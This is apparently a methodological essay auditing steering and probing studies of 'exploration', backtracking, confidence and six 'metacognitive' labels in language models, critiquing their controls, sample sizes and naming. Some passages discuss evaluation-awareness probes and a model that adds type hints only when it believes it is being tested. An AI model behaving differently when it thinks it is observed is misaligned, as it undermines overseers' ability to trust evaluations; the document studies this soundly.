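Researchers use the word for at least four behaviours, and each needs its own measurement.

| Behaviour | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | After stating an answer, the model writes "Wait" and reads the problem again. | Turns away from a line of reasoning or an answer |
| Trying distinct approaches | The model solves a geometry problem with coordinates, then with similar triangles. | Different methods or answers |
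| Switching topic in a search | While listing animals, the model moves from farm animals to sea animals. | Moves between categories |
| Exploring in a bandit problem | The model tries a slot machine whose payout it knows little about. | Options tried, and reward lost compared with always choosing the best one |

Backtracking, trying different methods and expressing doubt are separate behaviours, and a direction that changes one may not change the others. For example, a model can backtrack ten times while using a single method, or try three methods without expressing doubt about an answer.

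### Exploring in bandit problems

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) gave Mixtral-8x7B a bandit problem with two buttons and noisy payoffs. The model usually settled on one button after a few presses, even when both had an average payoff of 100. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, hardly changed this.

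The researchers then built a steering vector from past games. In each round t, they sampled 25 responses and calculated the entropy hₜ of the model's choices. The vector is

u = Σ hₜ(zₜ − z̄) / Σ hₜ

where zₜ is the activation at the end of the prompt in that round and z̄ is the average for the game. Rounds with more varied choices therefore count for more.

Adding u at layer 16 made the model's choices much more varied, while a vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The model's written thoughts also changed, with "variance" and "uncertainty" replacing words such as "reinforces" and "superior". A vector from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines.

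Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model represents uncertainty over its actions. However, entropy fell quickly during most games, so the early rounds received the largest weights. The vector could therefore represent "early in the game", and a model steered to treat round 17 like round 2 would also vary its choices and write about needing more data. The slot-machine test can't rule this out, because those games have early rounds too. Building the vector only from prompts at the same round could rule it out. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks information from one that presses buttons at random.

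Bandit games have other confounds. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options and varied their names. When the options had random names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B lost 16% of the reward it could have lost. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", it lost 79%. Models also explored much more when the payoffs were negative. A researcher who ignored this could mistake a direction that represents negative numbers for one that represents exploration.

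Making a model more uncertain does not necessarily make it explore better. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tried to strengthen the representation of uncertainty in an early layer of LLaMA3.1-70B. Even small changes left the model unable to perform an open-ended exploration task effectively. The intervention probably damaged the model, so the result is weak evidence about how uncertainty and exploration are related.

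### A backtracking vector without a clear meaning

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the "backtracking" direction that Venhoff and colleagues had found exists before a model learns to reason at length. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences, and ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which the reasoning model was trained.

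The vector comes from layer 10 activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence, minus the average over all sentences. This window usually covers the start of the previous sentence, so the word "Wait" doesn't contribute to the vector.

The vector from the base model made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as effectively as a vector from the reasoning model's own activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. The base model seems to represent something that precedes backtracking, which only the reasoning model uses as a cue to backtrack.

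The vector doesn't work simply by promoting particular words. The logit lens showed no significant boost to "wait" or "but" at layer 10. Vectors from later layers did promote these words but steered less effectively. The layer-10 vector also had a larger effect than random noise, the average activation, and directions for deduction and for setting up the problem. Noise alone still increased the use of "Wait" somewhat while the text stayed coherent, so a small part of any steering effect on the word may come from perturbing the activations, regardless of direction.

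The vector fails as a measure of backtracking, though. Its projection is positive on much ordinary text, and Ward and colleagues found backtracking without a positive projection as well as the reverse. In a separate post about the experiment, Ward, Lin and colleagues report inconclusive results on whether the vector represents "uncertainty", and they are not sure that it represents any single concept. This evidence supports no label stronger than "makes this reasoning model write 'Wait' more often".

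The experiment also showed that GPT-4o sometimes classifies backtracking as "uncertainty estimation". If a judge confuses the two, a contrast set for one will contain examples of the other, and the resulting directions will look more alike than they should. Steering also made the keyword count less reliable. GPT-4o classified 63% of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the two highest steering strengths. The researchers read such sentences themselves and judged about 83% to be backtracking.

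### Confidence and commitment

Cheng and colleagues tested the link between confidence and backtracking more directly. They studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model) on five sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions. They looked at answer proposals, sentences where the model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop reasoning.

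Depending on the model, 84% to 89% of the traces contained only one unique answer, but the models proposed it five to nine times on average before stopping. A word such as "Wait" or "But" followed more than half of the proposals in the middle of a trace, but no more than about 2% of the final ones.

The researchers built two directions from these proposals. For the confidence direction, they followed each proposal with a sentence in which the model rated its confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. For the commitment direction, they subtracted the average activation for earlier proposals from the average for final ones.

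They then tested each direction on both outcomes. The table shows the swing between adding and subtracting each direction at a single token.

| Model | Direction | Swing in probability of a backtracking word | Swing in stated confidence (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.72 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 0.556 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.29 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 0.641 | 1.22 |
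| DeepSeek distilled | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.09 |
| DeepSeek distilled | Commitment | 0.814 | 0.56 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the direction built to change it, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. If both directions represented a single axis from exploration to certainty, each should have changed both backtracking and stated confidence.

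The most natural explanation for this asymmetry is that the model's confidence influences whether it continues, while the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of the next word. The logit lens supports this. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction runs from words such as "questionable" to words such as "flawless", while the commitment direction runs from "However" and "But" to the start of the end-of-reasoning marker. "Continues or stops after an answer" is therefore a better name for the commitment direction than "certainty".

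The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers chose the best dataset and layer separately for each outcome, so the two numbers in a row can come from different vectors. This makes the commitment direction's failure more convincing, since even its best version barely changed confidence, but it slightly weakens the evidence for the confidence direction's success. Using one vector at one layer for both outcomes would be a stricter test.

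Cheng and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the confidence direction might only detect late positions. When they matched the two groups by position, the new direction kept 89% of its effect on backtracking. The direction might also have detected that the model was about to write "Wait". But a direction built from high and low probabilities of a backtracking word had little effect on stated confidence, so the confidence direction must contain something else. The paper doesn't compare these effects with those of random directions. Noise could explain an increase in backtracking, but it is unlikely to explain why adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects in all three models.

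### Two directions for one behaviour

Across the layers where the confidence direction worked best, its cosine with the commitment direction averaged 0.028 and reached at most 0.122. Pushing activations along the confidence direction therefore moves them very little along the commitment direction at the same layer, and that small overlap is very unlikely to explain the effect of the push. Later layers may still combine the two directions.

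The different results on stated confidence are a better reason to give the directions different names than the low cosine is. The researchers computed one direction after a question about confidence and the other at the end of an answer, and activations at such different positions can differ for many reasons. As with Kumaran's probes, estimation errors may also have lowered the cosine, because each direction came from at most 100 examples per group.

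The confidence direction is also an unreliable indicator of commitment. Its projection had rank correlations of 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen 3 with whether a proposal was final, and the highest possible value was 0.87. In the distilled model the correlation was zero, even though steering had its largest effect there. An operator could not use a monitor built on this direction to predict when the distilled model was about to stop.

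Steering throughout the rest of the trace had larger effects. Adding the confidence direction from a proposal in the middle of a trace onwards reduced the number of later proposals by an average of 4.18 and shortened the trace by 1,323 tokens. Subtracting it added 4.75 proposals and 2,511 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed in most cases. When the researchers steered towards confidence from the first token, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. They suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped.

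The next word is a poor measure of whether the model stops reasoning. At proposals followed by a backtracking word such as "Wait", one strong push towards confidence lowered the probability of such a word by 48 to 71 percentage points, but the share of traces that ended within 128 tokens rose by only 10 to 26 points. In many cases, the model must have continued reasoning without first writing a backtracking word.

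### Whether re-checking an answer is exploration

Returning to the same answer several times can still be useful. In a bandit problem, pressing a familiar button again gives a better estimate of its payoff, and a second calculation can catch a mistake. But most people would understand "exploration" to mean considering an alternative. Checking an answer with a new method is in between, because the model explores methods but not answers.

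Two of the paper's examples show the difference. In both, the researchers subtracted the confidence direction as the model was about to settle on an answer, and the response counts as backtracking. In a chemistry problem, Qwen 3 began to consider a new possibility, that it had misidentified one of the compounds. In a word problem about paying for lunch, the distilled model only reread the question and restarted the same calculation.

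The effect on final answers suggests that re-checking is more common. Cheng and colleagues selected wrong proposals on problems the model had shown it could solve, and let the model continue from them. The figures below pool the results across the three models, and include results for correct proposals on problems the model sometimes got wrong.

| | Towards confidence | No steering | Away from confidence |
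|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals that ended in the right answer | 13% | 16% | 18% |
| Right proposals that ended in a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 11% |

Steering away from confidence made the models slightly more likely to change their answer, whether it was right or wrong, but this result rests on fewer than 200 proposals of each kind. The steering added nearly five proposals to a trace and changed few answers, so it mostly produced more re-checking. "Re-opens an answer" therefore describes the low-confidence end better than "exploration", unless a count of methods shows that the extra checks take new approaches. The paper counts unique answers but not methods.

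### Switching category in a list

In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) studied exploration in a task without any reasoning. They asked five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many animals as they could. People who do this tend to name several animals of one kind before moving on to another, much as a foraging animal leaves a patch when food runs low. The researchers counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it.

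They trained a logistic regression on the activations just before each animal to predict whether the model was about to switch. In Gemma-2-9B, the best AUROC was 0.72, on categories not seen in training. This rules out the simplest objection, that the classifier had learned which animals tend to come before a switch. The projection onto the resulting direction also rose steadily as the model approached a switch.

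This rise could reflect a growing tendency to explore, a count of the animals named since the last switch, or a category that is running out. The researchers found evidence for the third explanation. They used a relative of the logit lens to list the 25 words most active in the middle of the network, and the model was more likely to switch when this list contained fewer unnamed animals from the current category. To separate these explanations, one could compare activations after the third animal in a category between cases where the model is about to switch and cases where it is about to continue.

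Steering worked well at some layers. At layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B, adding the direction raised the share of animals that began a new category from 0.29 to 0.70, while a random vector of the same length left it at 0.29. Subtracting the direction lowered the share to 0.07, compared with 0.32 for the random vector.

Elsewhere the results were less clear. At layer 20 of the same model, subtracting the direction increased switching to 0.62. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, every push increased it:

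| Steering at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B | Switch rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Direction added | 0.76 |
| Random vector in the same test | 0.61 |
| Direction subtracted | 0.51 |
| Random vector in the same test | 0.56 |

The random control is also weaker than it looks. At layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, random vectors gave switch rates of 0.23 in one test and 0.64 in the other. A random vector and its opposite are equally likely, so averaging over many vectors should have given similar rates. The researchers seem to have used only one or two. If so, the paper's tiny p-values show that the direction differs from those vectors, but a larger set would be needed to show that it is unusual.

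Repetition can also lower the switch rate, just as it distorted the lengths of the steered reasoning traces discussed earlier. In the published example for layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B, the model lists 21 animals after the direction is subtracted, but only ten distinct ones, with cows and goats appearing four times each. A model that repeats "cow" isn't exploiting its knowledge of farm animals, so Leckie and colleagues should have counted distinct animals as well as switches.

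Uncertainty and exploration went together in this task, since the models gave lower probabilities to animals that began a new category. But a model could put nearly all its probability on leaving the farm animals and still spread it across dozens of other animals, so a low probability for the next word is weak evidence of uncertainty about whether to switch. "About to leave the current category of animals" is a fair name for the direction until someone tests it on other kinds of search.

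### Tests for the label

The "exploration" end of such a direction could represent exploration itself, low confidence, or only words such as "Wait". These three explanations make different predictions.

| Measurement | Exploration | Low confidence | "Wait" and similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers or methods after steering | More | Perhaps more | No more |
| Willingness to bet on the answer after steering | Need not change | Lower | No change |
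| Projection with one button press left instead of ten | Lower | The same | The same |
| Categories in a list of animals after steering | More, with few repeats | Hard to predict | No more |

The number of **distinct answers and methods** should replace the number of backtracking words as the main outcome. A program can count different answers. To count methods, a judge could read each attempt with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" removed, then group the attempts that use the same approach. Problems that can be solved in several known ways are best for this. As in the tests for "reasoning depth", the steered and unsteered traces should be equally long.

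Confidence should be measured separately, without relying on the wording of the trace. The researcher could interrupt the model at a proposal, have it answer immediately many times, and record how often it gives the same answer. This measures how settled the answer is. A bet with a real penalty for being wrong could measure how likely the model thinks it is to be right. If steering increases the number of methods but leaves both measures unchanged, "exploration" is a good name for the direction, and the researcher should drop "certainty".

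A researcher has to test exploration and certainty separately. A direction for exploration could come from button games that differ only in the number of presses left, so the model has the same information in both groups. A direction for confidence could come from proposals that all lead to backtracking but have different confidence ratings. The researcher can then test each direction on both outcomes, as Cheng and colleagues did. If each direction changes only its own outcome, the original label combined two separate things.

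It also matters how far each end moves behaviour from the unsteered model. If the number of methods rises from two to four at one end and stays at two at the other, the swing is two, but the evidence supports a name for only the first end. A model that is already nearly certain may have no room to become more certain, which is why ratings close to 9 hardly rose in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

Tasks in which the model doesn't write "Wait" can show whether the "exploration" label describes more than that habit of reasoning models. Examples include button games, lists of animals, and a research task in which the model chooses search queries. In the research task, an exploring model should try new topics when it has many queries left and return to the most promising topic when it has few. A direction that only promotes "Wait" would not change the model's choice of queries. One that lowers confidence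 might make the model repeat similar queries to confirm what it has already found.

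## A worked audit of six published labels

The tests in the previous sections also work on published labels. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, named six directions: "evaluation awareness", "self-assessed capability", "perceived risk", "computational effort", "audience expertise" and "intentionality". They call these functional metacognitive states, meaning internal variables that affect how a model reasons without encoding the content of the task. The paper suits an audit because it tests every label by both probing and steering, and its appendices contain enough detail to check the results.

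### The design

For each label, the researchers wrote 200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the framing before it. This is a strength, because the topic and difficulty of the questions can't explain the results.

| Label | Positive framing | Negative framing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will be scored | A friend is asking casually |
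| Self-assessed capability | The model is a mathematical expert | The model is small and often wrong |
| Perceived risk | The task is safety-critical | It is practice, with nothing at stake |
| Computational effort | Answer immediately, without explaining | Take time and show all the reasoning |
| Audience expertise | Explain to a PhD researcher | Explain to a five-year-old |
| Intentionality | Give only a precise, factual answer | Explore the topic creatively |

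The researchers used four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 14, 30 and 235 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, using 80% of the examples and keeping 20% for testing. At the best layers, average accuracy across the six labels was 0.63 in the smallest model, 0.85 in the 14B model, 1.00 in the two larger Qwen models and 0.74 in Llama-4. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and report an average accuracy of 0.81 for the Qwen models.

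To steer the models, the researchers scaled each probe's weights to length one and added or subtracted the resulting vector (α = ±1) while the models solved GSM8K maths problems. They scored the answers by counting features that should accompany each label, such as section headings for evaluation awareness and technical terms for audience expertise. They conclude that the directions represent genuine internal states, which can be controlled independently.

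### What a word-only classifier would score

The framings come from fixed templates, so a classifier that looked only for words such as "scored" and "friend" should separate the two groups almost perfectly. Li, Bai and colleagues don't report this baseline. A probe accuracy of 1.00 therefore shows that the activations contain information about which instruction the model was given, but not that the model has assessed its own ability or the risks of a mistake.

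The results for "computational effort" in the 30B model make this concern more serious. The probe is already perfect at layer 0, the output of the first transformer block. At that point, the last token has received information from earlier tokens only once, mostly as a weighted mixture of their individual vectors, so a probe there is close to a word-only classifier.

The SimpleQA test changes the questions but reuses the same framings. Passing it rules out a probe that responds only to maths content, but a word-only classifier would also pass. Even so, the 30B model's probe for perceived risk fell from 1.00 to 0.50, which is chance.

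*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports a harder test for evaluation awareness. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, then rewrote some of the requests in benchmark formats such as multiple choice. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. After retraining on both kinds of prompt, each in both formats, it misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests.

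A similar test for Li, Bai and colleagues' direction would check whether it tracks the word "scored" or evaluation of the model. It could include a user who wants help with homework that a teacher will score, and a benchmark question that isn't labelled as one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this by building its probe from 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic, and testing it on four datasets that weren't used to build it.

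### How many examples there were

Every probe accuracy reported for Llama-4 and the 235B model is a multiple of one seventh (0.14, 0.29, 0.43, 0.57, 0.71, 0.86 or 1.00). A test set of 80 examples, a fifth of 400, would produce many other values. These two models almost certainly had only seven test examples per label, or about 35 examples in total, although the paper gives 400 for every model.

Seven correct answers out of seven are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 59%, the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual error bars are much too narrow for small test sets. For seven out of seven, the usual formula would give an error bar of zero width. Llama-4's "below chance" result for audience expertise is three correct answers out of seven, which is almost no evidence about the model.

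The transfer figure of 81% is the average for the three smaller Qwen models. Including the 235B model lowers it to 79%, and including Llama-4 as well lowers it to 74%. The transfer scores for these two models are all multiples of one quarter, so they are probably based on four prompts per label.

In the table for the 0.6B model, the accuracies for evaluation awareness and audience expertise are identical at all ten layers shown, even though the two labels use different questions. This is most likely a copying error.

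The 0.6B model also shows why a failed probe is hard to interpret. The intentionality probe scored 0.50, but the model's answers differed clearly between the two framings, with average scores of 2.68 and 0.66, so the model must have used the instruction, perhaps by attending to it while writing. The rise in probe accuracy with model size is therefore weak evidence that larger models acquire new metacognitive states.

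### Steering compared with prompting

If a direction represents what its framing evokes, steering along it should change the answers the way the framing does. The paper reports both effects but doesn't compare them systematically. The table shows the score with the positive framing minus the score with the negative framing, and the score with the direction added minus the score with it subtracted.

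| Label | 14B: framing | 14B: steering | 30B: framing | 30B: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | −0.21 | −0.50 | +0.64 | −0.18 |
| Self-assessed capability | +2.11 | +0.29 | +1.88 | −0.14 |
| Perceived risk | −0.29 | +0.01 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Computational effort | +4.94 | −0.14 | +4.79 | +0.44 |
| Audience expertise | +2.00 | −0.05 | +1.82 | −0.04 |
| Intentionality | +3.50 | +0.02 | +3.31 | +0.13 |

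The signs agree in only five of the 12 cases. Across all five models, 15 of the 30 steering effects are positive, 12 are negative and three are zero. We would expect roughly this split if steering had no consistent effect.

The paper has no random-direction control, so even the larger effects are hard to attribute to the labels. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured the effect of random directions in Qwen3-14B, one of the models audited here. They steered the model against sycophancy, adjusting the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed its predictions on unrelated text equally. On average, the random directions had 26.5% of the labelled direction's effect.

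The pushes may also have been too weak. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) gives a typical activation length of about 50 at layer 10 of an unquantised Qwen model. A vector of length one would be a push of only 2% of that length, while the paper's steering was equivalent to 9% to 14%. The comparison is rough because activation lengths vary between models and layers, and Li, Bai and colleagues don't report theirs.

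They report that steering becomes more effective as models grow. The average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, rises from 0.06 in the 0.6B model to 0.17 and 0.18 in the next two. But the number of test questions falls from 200 to 16, which makes random errors about 3.5 times as large. Multiplying 0.06 by 3.5 gives 0.21, so noise alone could explain the increase.

A fixed α is also a problem for this comparison. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, also found that steering seemed to grow stronger with model size across Qwen3 models when they measured steering strength in raw units. They then scaled each steering vector to a fraction of the activation's length, and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. Steering still worked in every model, but the trend with size was no longer significant.

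### "Computational effort" is the wrong way round

The positive framing for "computational effort" is an instruction to answer immediately, and shorter answers score higher. More "effort" therefore means less reasoning text. Even with the sign reversed, the label would describe only the amount of text, which is the simplest meaning of "reasoning depth" discussed earlier.

The paper's strongest steering result is for this label in the 30B model. Adding the direction cut the average answer from 686 words to 491, while accuracy rose from 81% (13 of 16 questions) to 88% (14 of 16). The total reduction was about 3,100 words, roughly the length of one answer that runs to the 4,096-token limit. A single such answer in the unsteered condition could therefore account for all of it, and reporting the median length would show whether it did. Subtracting the direction didn't make the answers longer.

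The 0.6B model was tested on a larger sample of 200 questions, and its average length fell from 290 words with the direction subtracted to 283 with it added. This could be a small real effect, but the average length rose in the 14B model.

### Evaluation awareness and a prediction that cannot fail

Li, Bai and colleagues expected steering towards evaluation awareness to make answers more formal, but in the 14B and 30B models it made them less formal. They call this result "informative" and suggest that the direction and the formality score have opposite signs. But if an increase in formality supports the label and a decrease can be explained this way, neither result could count against the label.

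Researchers can use the framings to set the prediction in advance. In the 14B model, telling the model that its answer would be scored made its answers slightly less formal, as did steering, so the researchers may have chosen the wrong outcome for this model. In the 30B model, the framing made answers more formal and steering made them less formal, which counts against the claim of control. But the evidence is weak, because the test used only 16 questions and both adding and subtracting the direction reduced formality.

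With a larger sample, the control claim would fail if steering consistently had the opposite effect to the framing, or no more effect than random directions. The tracking claim would fail if the projection were high for the user with scored homework and low for the unannounced benchmark question. A better steering test would measure a behaviour known to depend on evaluation, such as the earlier model's habit of adding type hints only when it believes it is being tested.

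### Capability and unfinished answers

The paper presents self-assessed capability in the 14B model as its best evidence that steering affects the quality of reasoning. The model answered 4 of 16 questions correctly (25%) with the direction subtracted, 6 (38%) without steering and 7 (44%) with the direction added. Adding the direction therefore gained one correct answer over the unsteered model and three over subtracting it. Even if those three were the only answers that differed between the two steered conditions, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25.

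An unsteered accuracy of 38% is also suspiciously low for grade-school maths. The 30B model scored 81% to 94%, but only after the researchers discarded an earlier run, limited to 256 tokens, as an artifact. They don't mention repeating the 14B run. The 14B model's answers average about 148 words, roughly what fits in 256 tokens of mathematical text, and only a quarter of its unsteered answers contain a boxed result. The same limit probably cut most of them off. If so, the accuracy figures partly measure how quickly the model reaches an answer.

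Wording about ability can affect whether a model finishes its answer. *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2026) tested expressions of self-doubt separately from instructions to check an answer. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to show its reasoning, adding self-doubt raised the share of unfinished answers from 7.6% to 14.2%. A change in accuracy could therefore come from answers reaching the token limit rather than from better or worse reasoning.

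The results from the 30B model, which had a longer limit, don't support the label. Adding the capability direction increased hedging and reduced the number of correct answers from 14 to 13.

### Whether the model ignores its audience

Probes decoded audience expertise with an accuracy of 0.83 in the 14B model and 0.99 in the 30B model, but steering hardly changed the answers. Li, Bai and colleagues conclude that the models encode the audience's expertise without acting on it. The framing results contradict this. Both models wrote very differently for a researcher and a child, so they clearly use information about the audience, though not necessarily through this direction.

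The steering test also had little chance of succeeding. The researchers built the direction from general knowledge questions but tested it on GSM8K, where problems such as counting seashells rarely require technical terms. Probe weights can also make poor steering vectors, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found for answer correctness. Repeating the test on the original kind of question, with a difference-of-means direction and stronger steering, would be much more informative.

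The result isn't consistent across models. In the 235B model, the effect was −0.50 when the researchers steered along this direction alone and +0.85 when they added all six directions together. The two tests used different questions and comparisons, but neither number fits the paper's description of the direction as inert.

### Six directions or fewer

The case for six independent states rests partly on the cosines between the probes, which never exceed 0.25. But each probe had at most 320 training examples, so estimation errors may have lowered the cosines, as with Kumaran's probes. The paper doesn't report the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of the data for one label.

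One component explains 68% to 97% of the variance in the differences of means, depending on the model. Li, Bai and colleagues interpret it as a shared signal that someone has modified the prompt. However, both prompts in every pair contain a framing, so subtracting one activation from the other should largely cancel such a signal. The component could instead reflect something like the length or tone of the framings.

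A more direct test would apply each probe to the prompts for the other five labels. "Computational effort" and "intentionality" are the obvious pair to check, because both contrast a bare answer with a longer discussion and both have scoring rules that reward brevity.

The researchers instead added all six directions at once and counted how many scores rose. Five of the six rose in the 30B model, which they take as evidence of independent control. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least one of the five models would do this well 44% of the time. Across all five models, 16 of the 30 scores rose.

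The published examples give a misleading impression of this experiment. Steering cut two of the 30B model's answers from 739 words to 53 and from 757 to 48, but the average over all 16 answers fell only from 669 to 636. The other 14 answers must therefore have grown by about 62 words on average, although the paper describes the steered answers as consistently shorter.

### Verdicts

The names in the last column describe the two framings because the probes have been shown to detect them. The tracking verdicts rely mainly on the 14B and 30B models.

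| Label | Tracking | Control | Use | Specificity | Better-supported name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Framing only | Unsupported; opposite to the framing in 30B | Not tested | Not shown | "Told it will be scored / asked by a friend" |
| Self-assessed capability | Framing only | Unsupported; one extra correct answer in 14B, reversed in 30B | Not tested | Not shown | "Told it is an expert / error-prone" |
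| Perceived risk | Framing only; at chance on new questions in 30B | Inconsistent | Not tested | Not shown | "Told the task is critical / practice" |
| Computational effort | Framing only; sign reversed | Weak evidence for shorter answers | Not tested | Doubtful; overlaps with intentionality | "Told to answer at once / show reasoning" |
| Audience expertise | Framing only | Unresolved; unsuitable test | Not tested | Not shown | "Told to write for a researcher / child" |
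| Intentionality | Framing only | Inconsistent | Not tested | Doubtful; overlaps with effort | "Told to answer only / explore" |

None of the labels has evidence for the use claim because the researchers didn't ablate the directions. Subtracting a fixed vector is a different intervention because it preserves the differences between prompts along that direction.

### What a paper should report

Small details of the procedure can affect scores more than the effect under study does. Noël compared 12 implementations of the same published description of an evaluation-awareness score. The implementations differed in choices such as which tokens to drop and which layers to include, and these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the scores, more than any other single factor.

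Researchers also need to show that a direction can pass their tests. Luo and colleagues included a direction that makes a model continue English text in French, and it passed all their tests in both models. For steering, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends checking tasks on which the model is already at least 95% accurate. It also recommends comparing steering with simply raising the scores of the desired output tokens, to show whether the steering vector does anything more.

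| What to report | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| All prompts, including the chat formatting, and how the examples were split | Whether the same wording appears in training and testing |
| Token positions, layers and the rule for choosing them | Whether the result depends on unstated choices |
| Correct answers and totals for every model and label | Whether a score of 1.00 means 80 out of 80 or 7 out of 7 |
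| Scores for a word-only classifier and shuffled labels | Whether the probe detects more than wording |
| Every probe's accuracy on the other labels' prompts | Whether the labels name different things |
| Steering strength as a share of activation length | Whether pushes are comparable between models |
| Effects of random and rival directions, with their cosines to the labelled one | Whether the effect is specific |
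| Token limits, unfinished answers and median lengths | Whether truncation or one long answer explains the result |
| Ablation results | Whether the model relies on the direction |
| The predicted sign, and the result that would refute the label | Whether the label could have failed |

The cosines matter because a control can contain much of the direction it is supposed to test, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's altered vectors did. Luo and colleagues built one set of controls by randomly swapping the two sides of their contrast pairs, and a quarter of those controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the original direction.

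Li, Bai and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers can fill many of these gaps. The word-only classifier is the easiest place to start, since it needs the 400 prompts for each label but no language model. Rerunning the 14B capability test with a 4,096-token limit would then show whether the gain in accuracy remains when the model has room to finish its answers.
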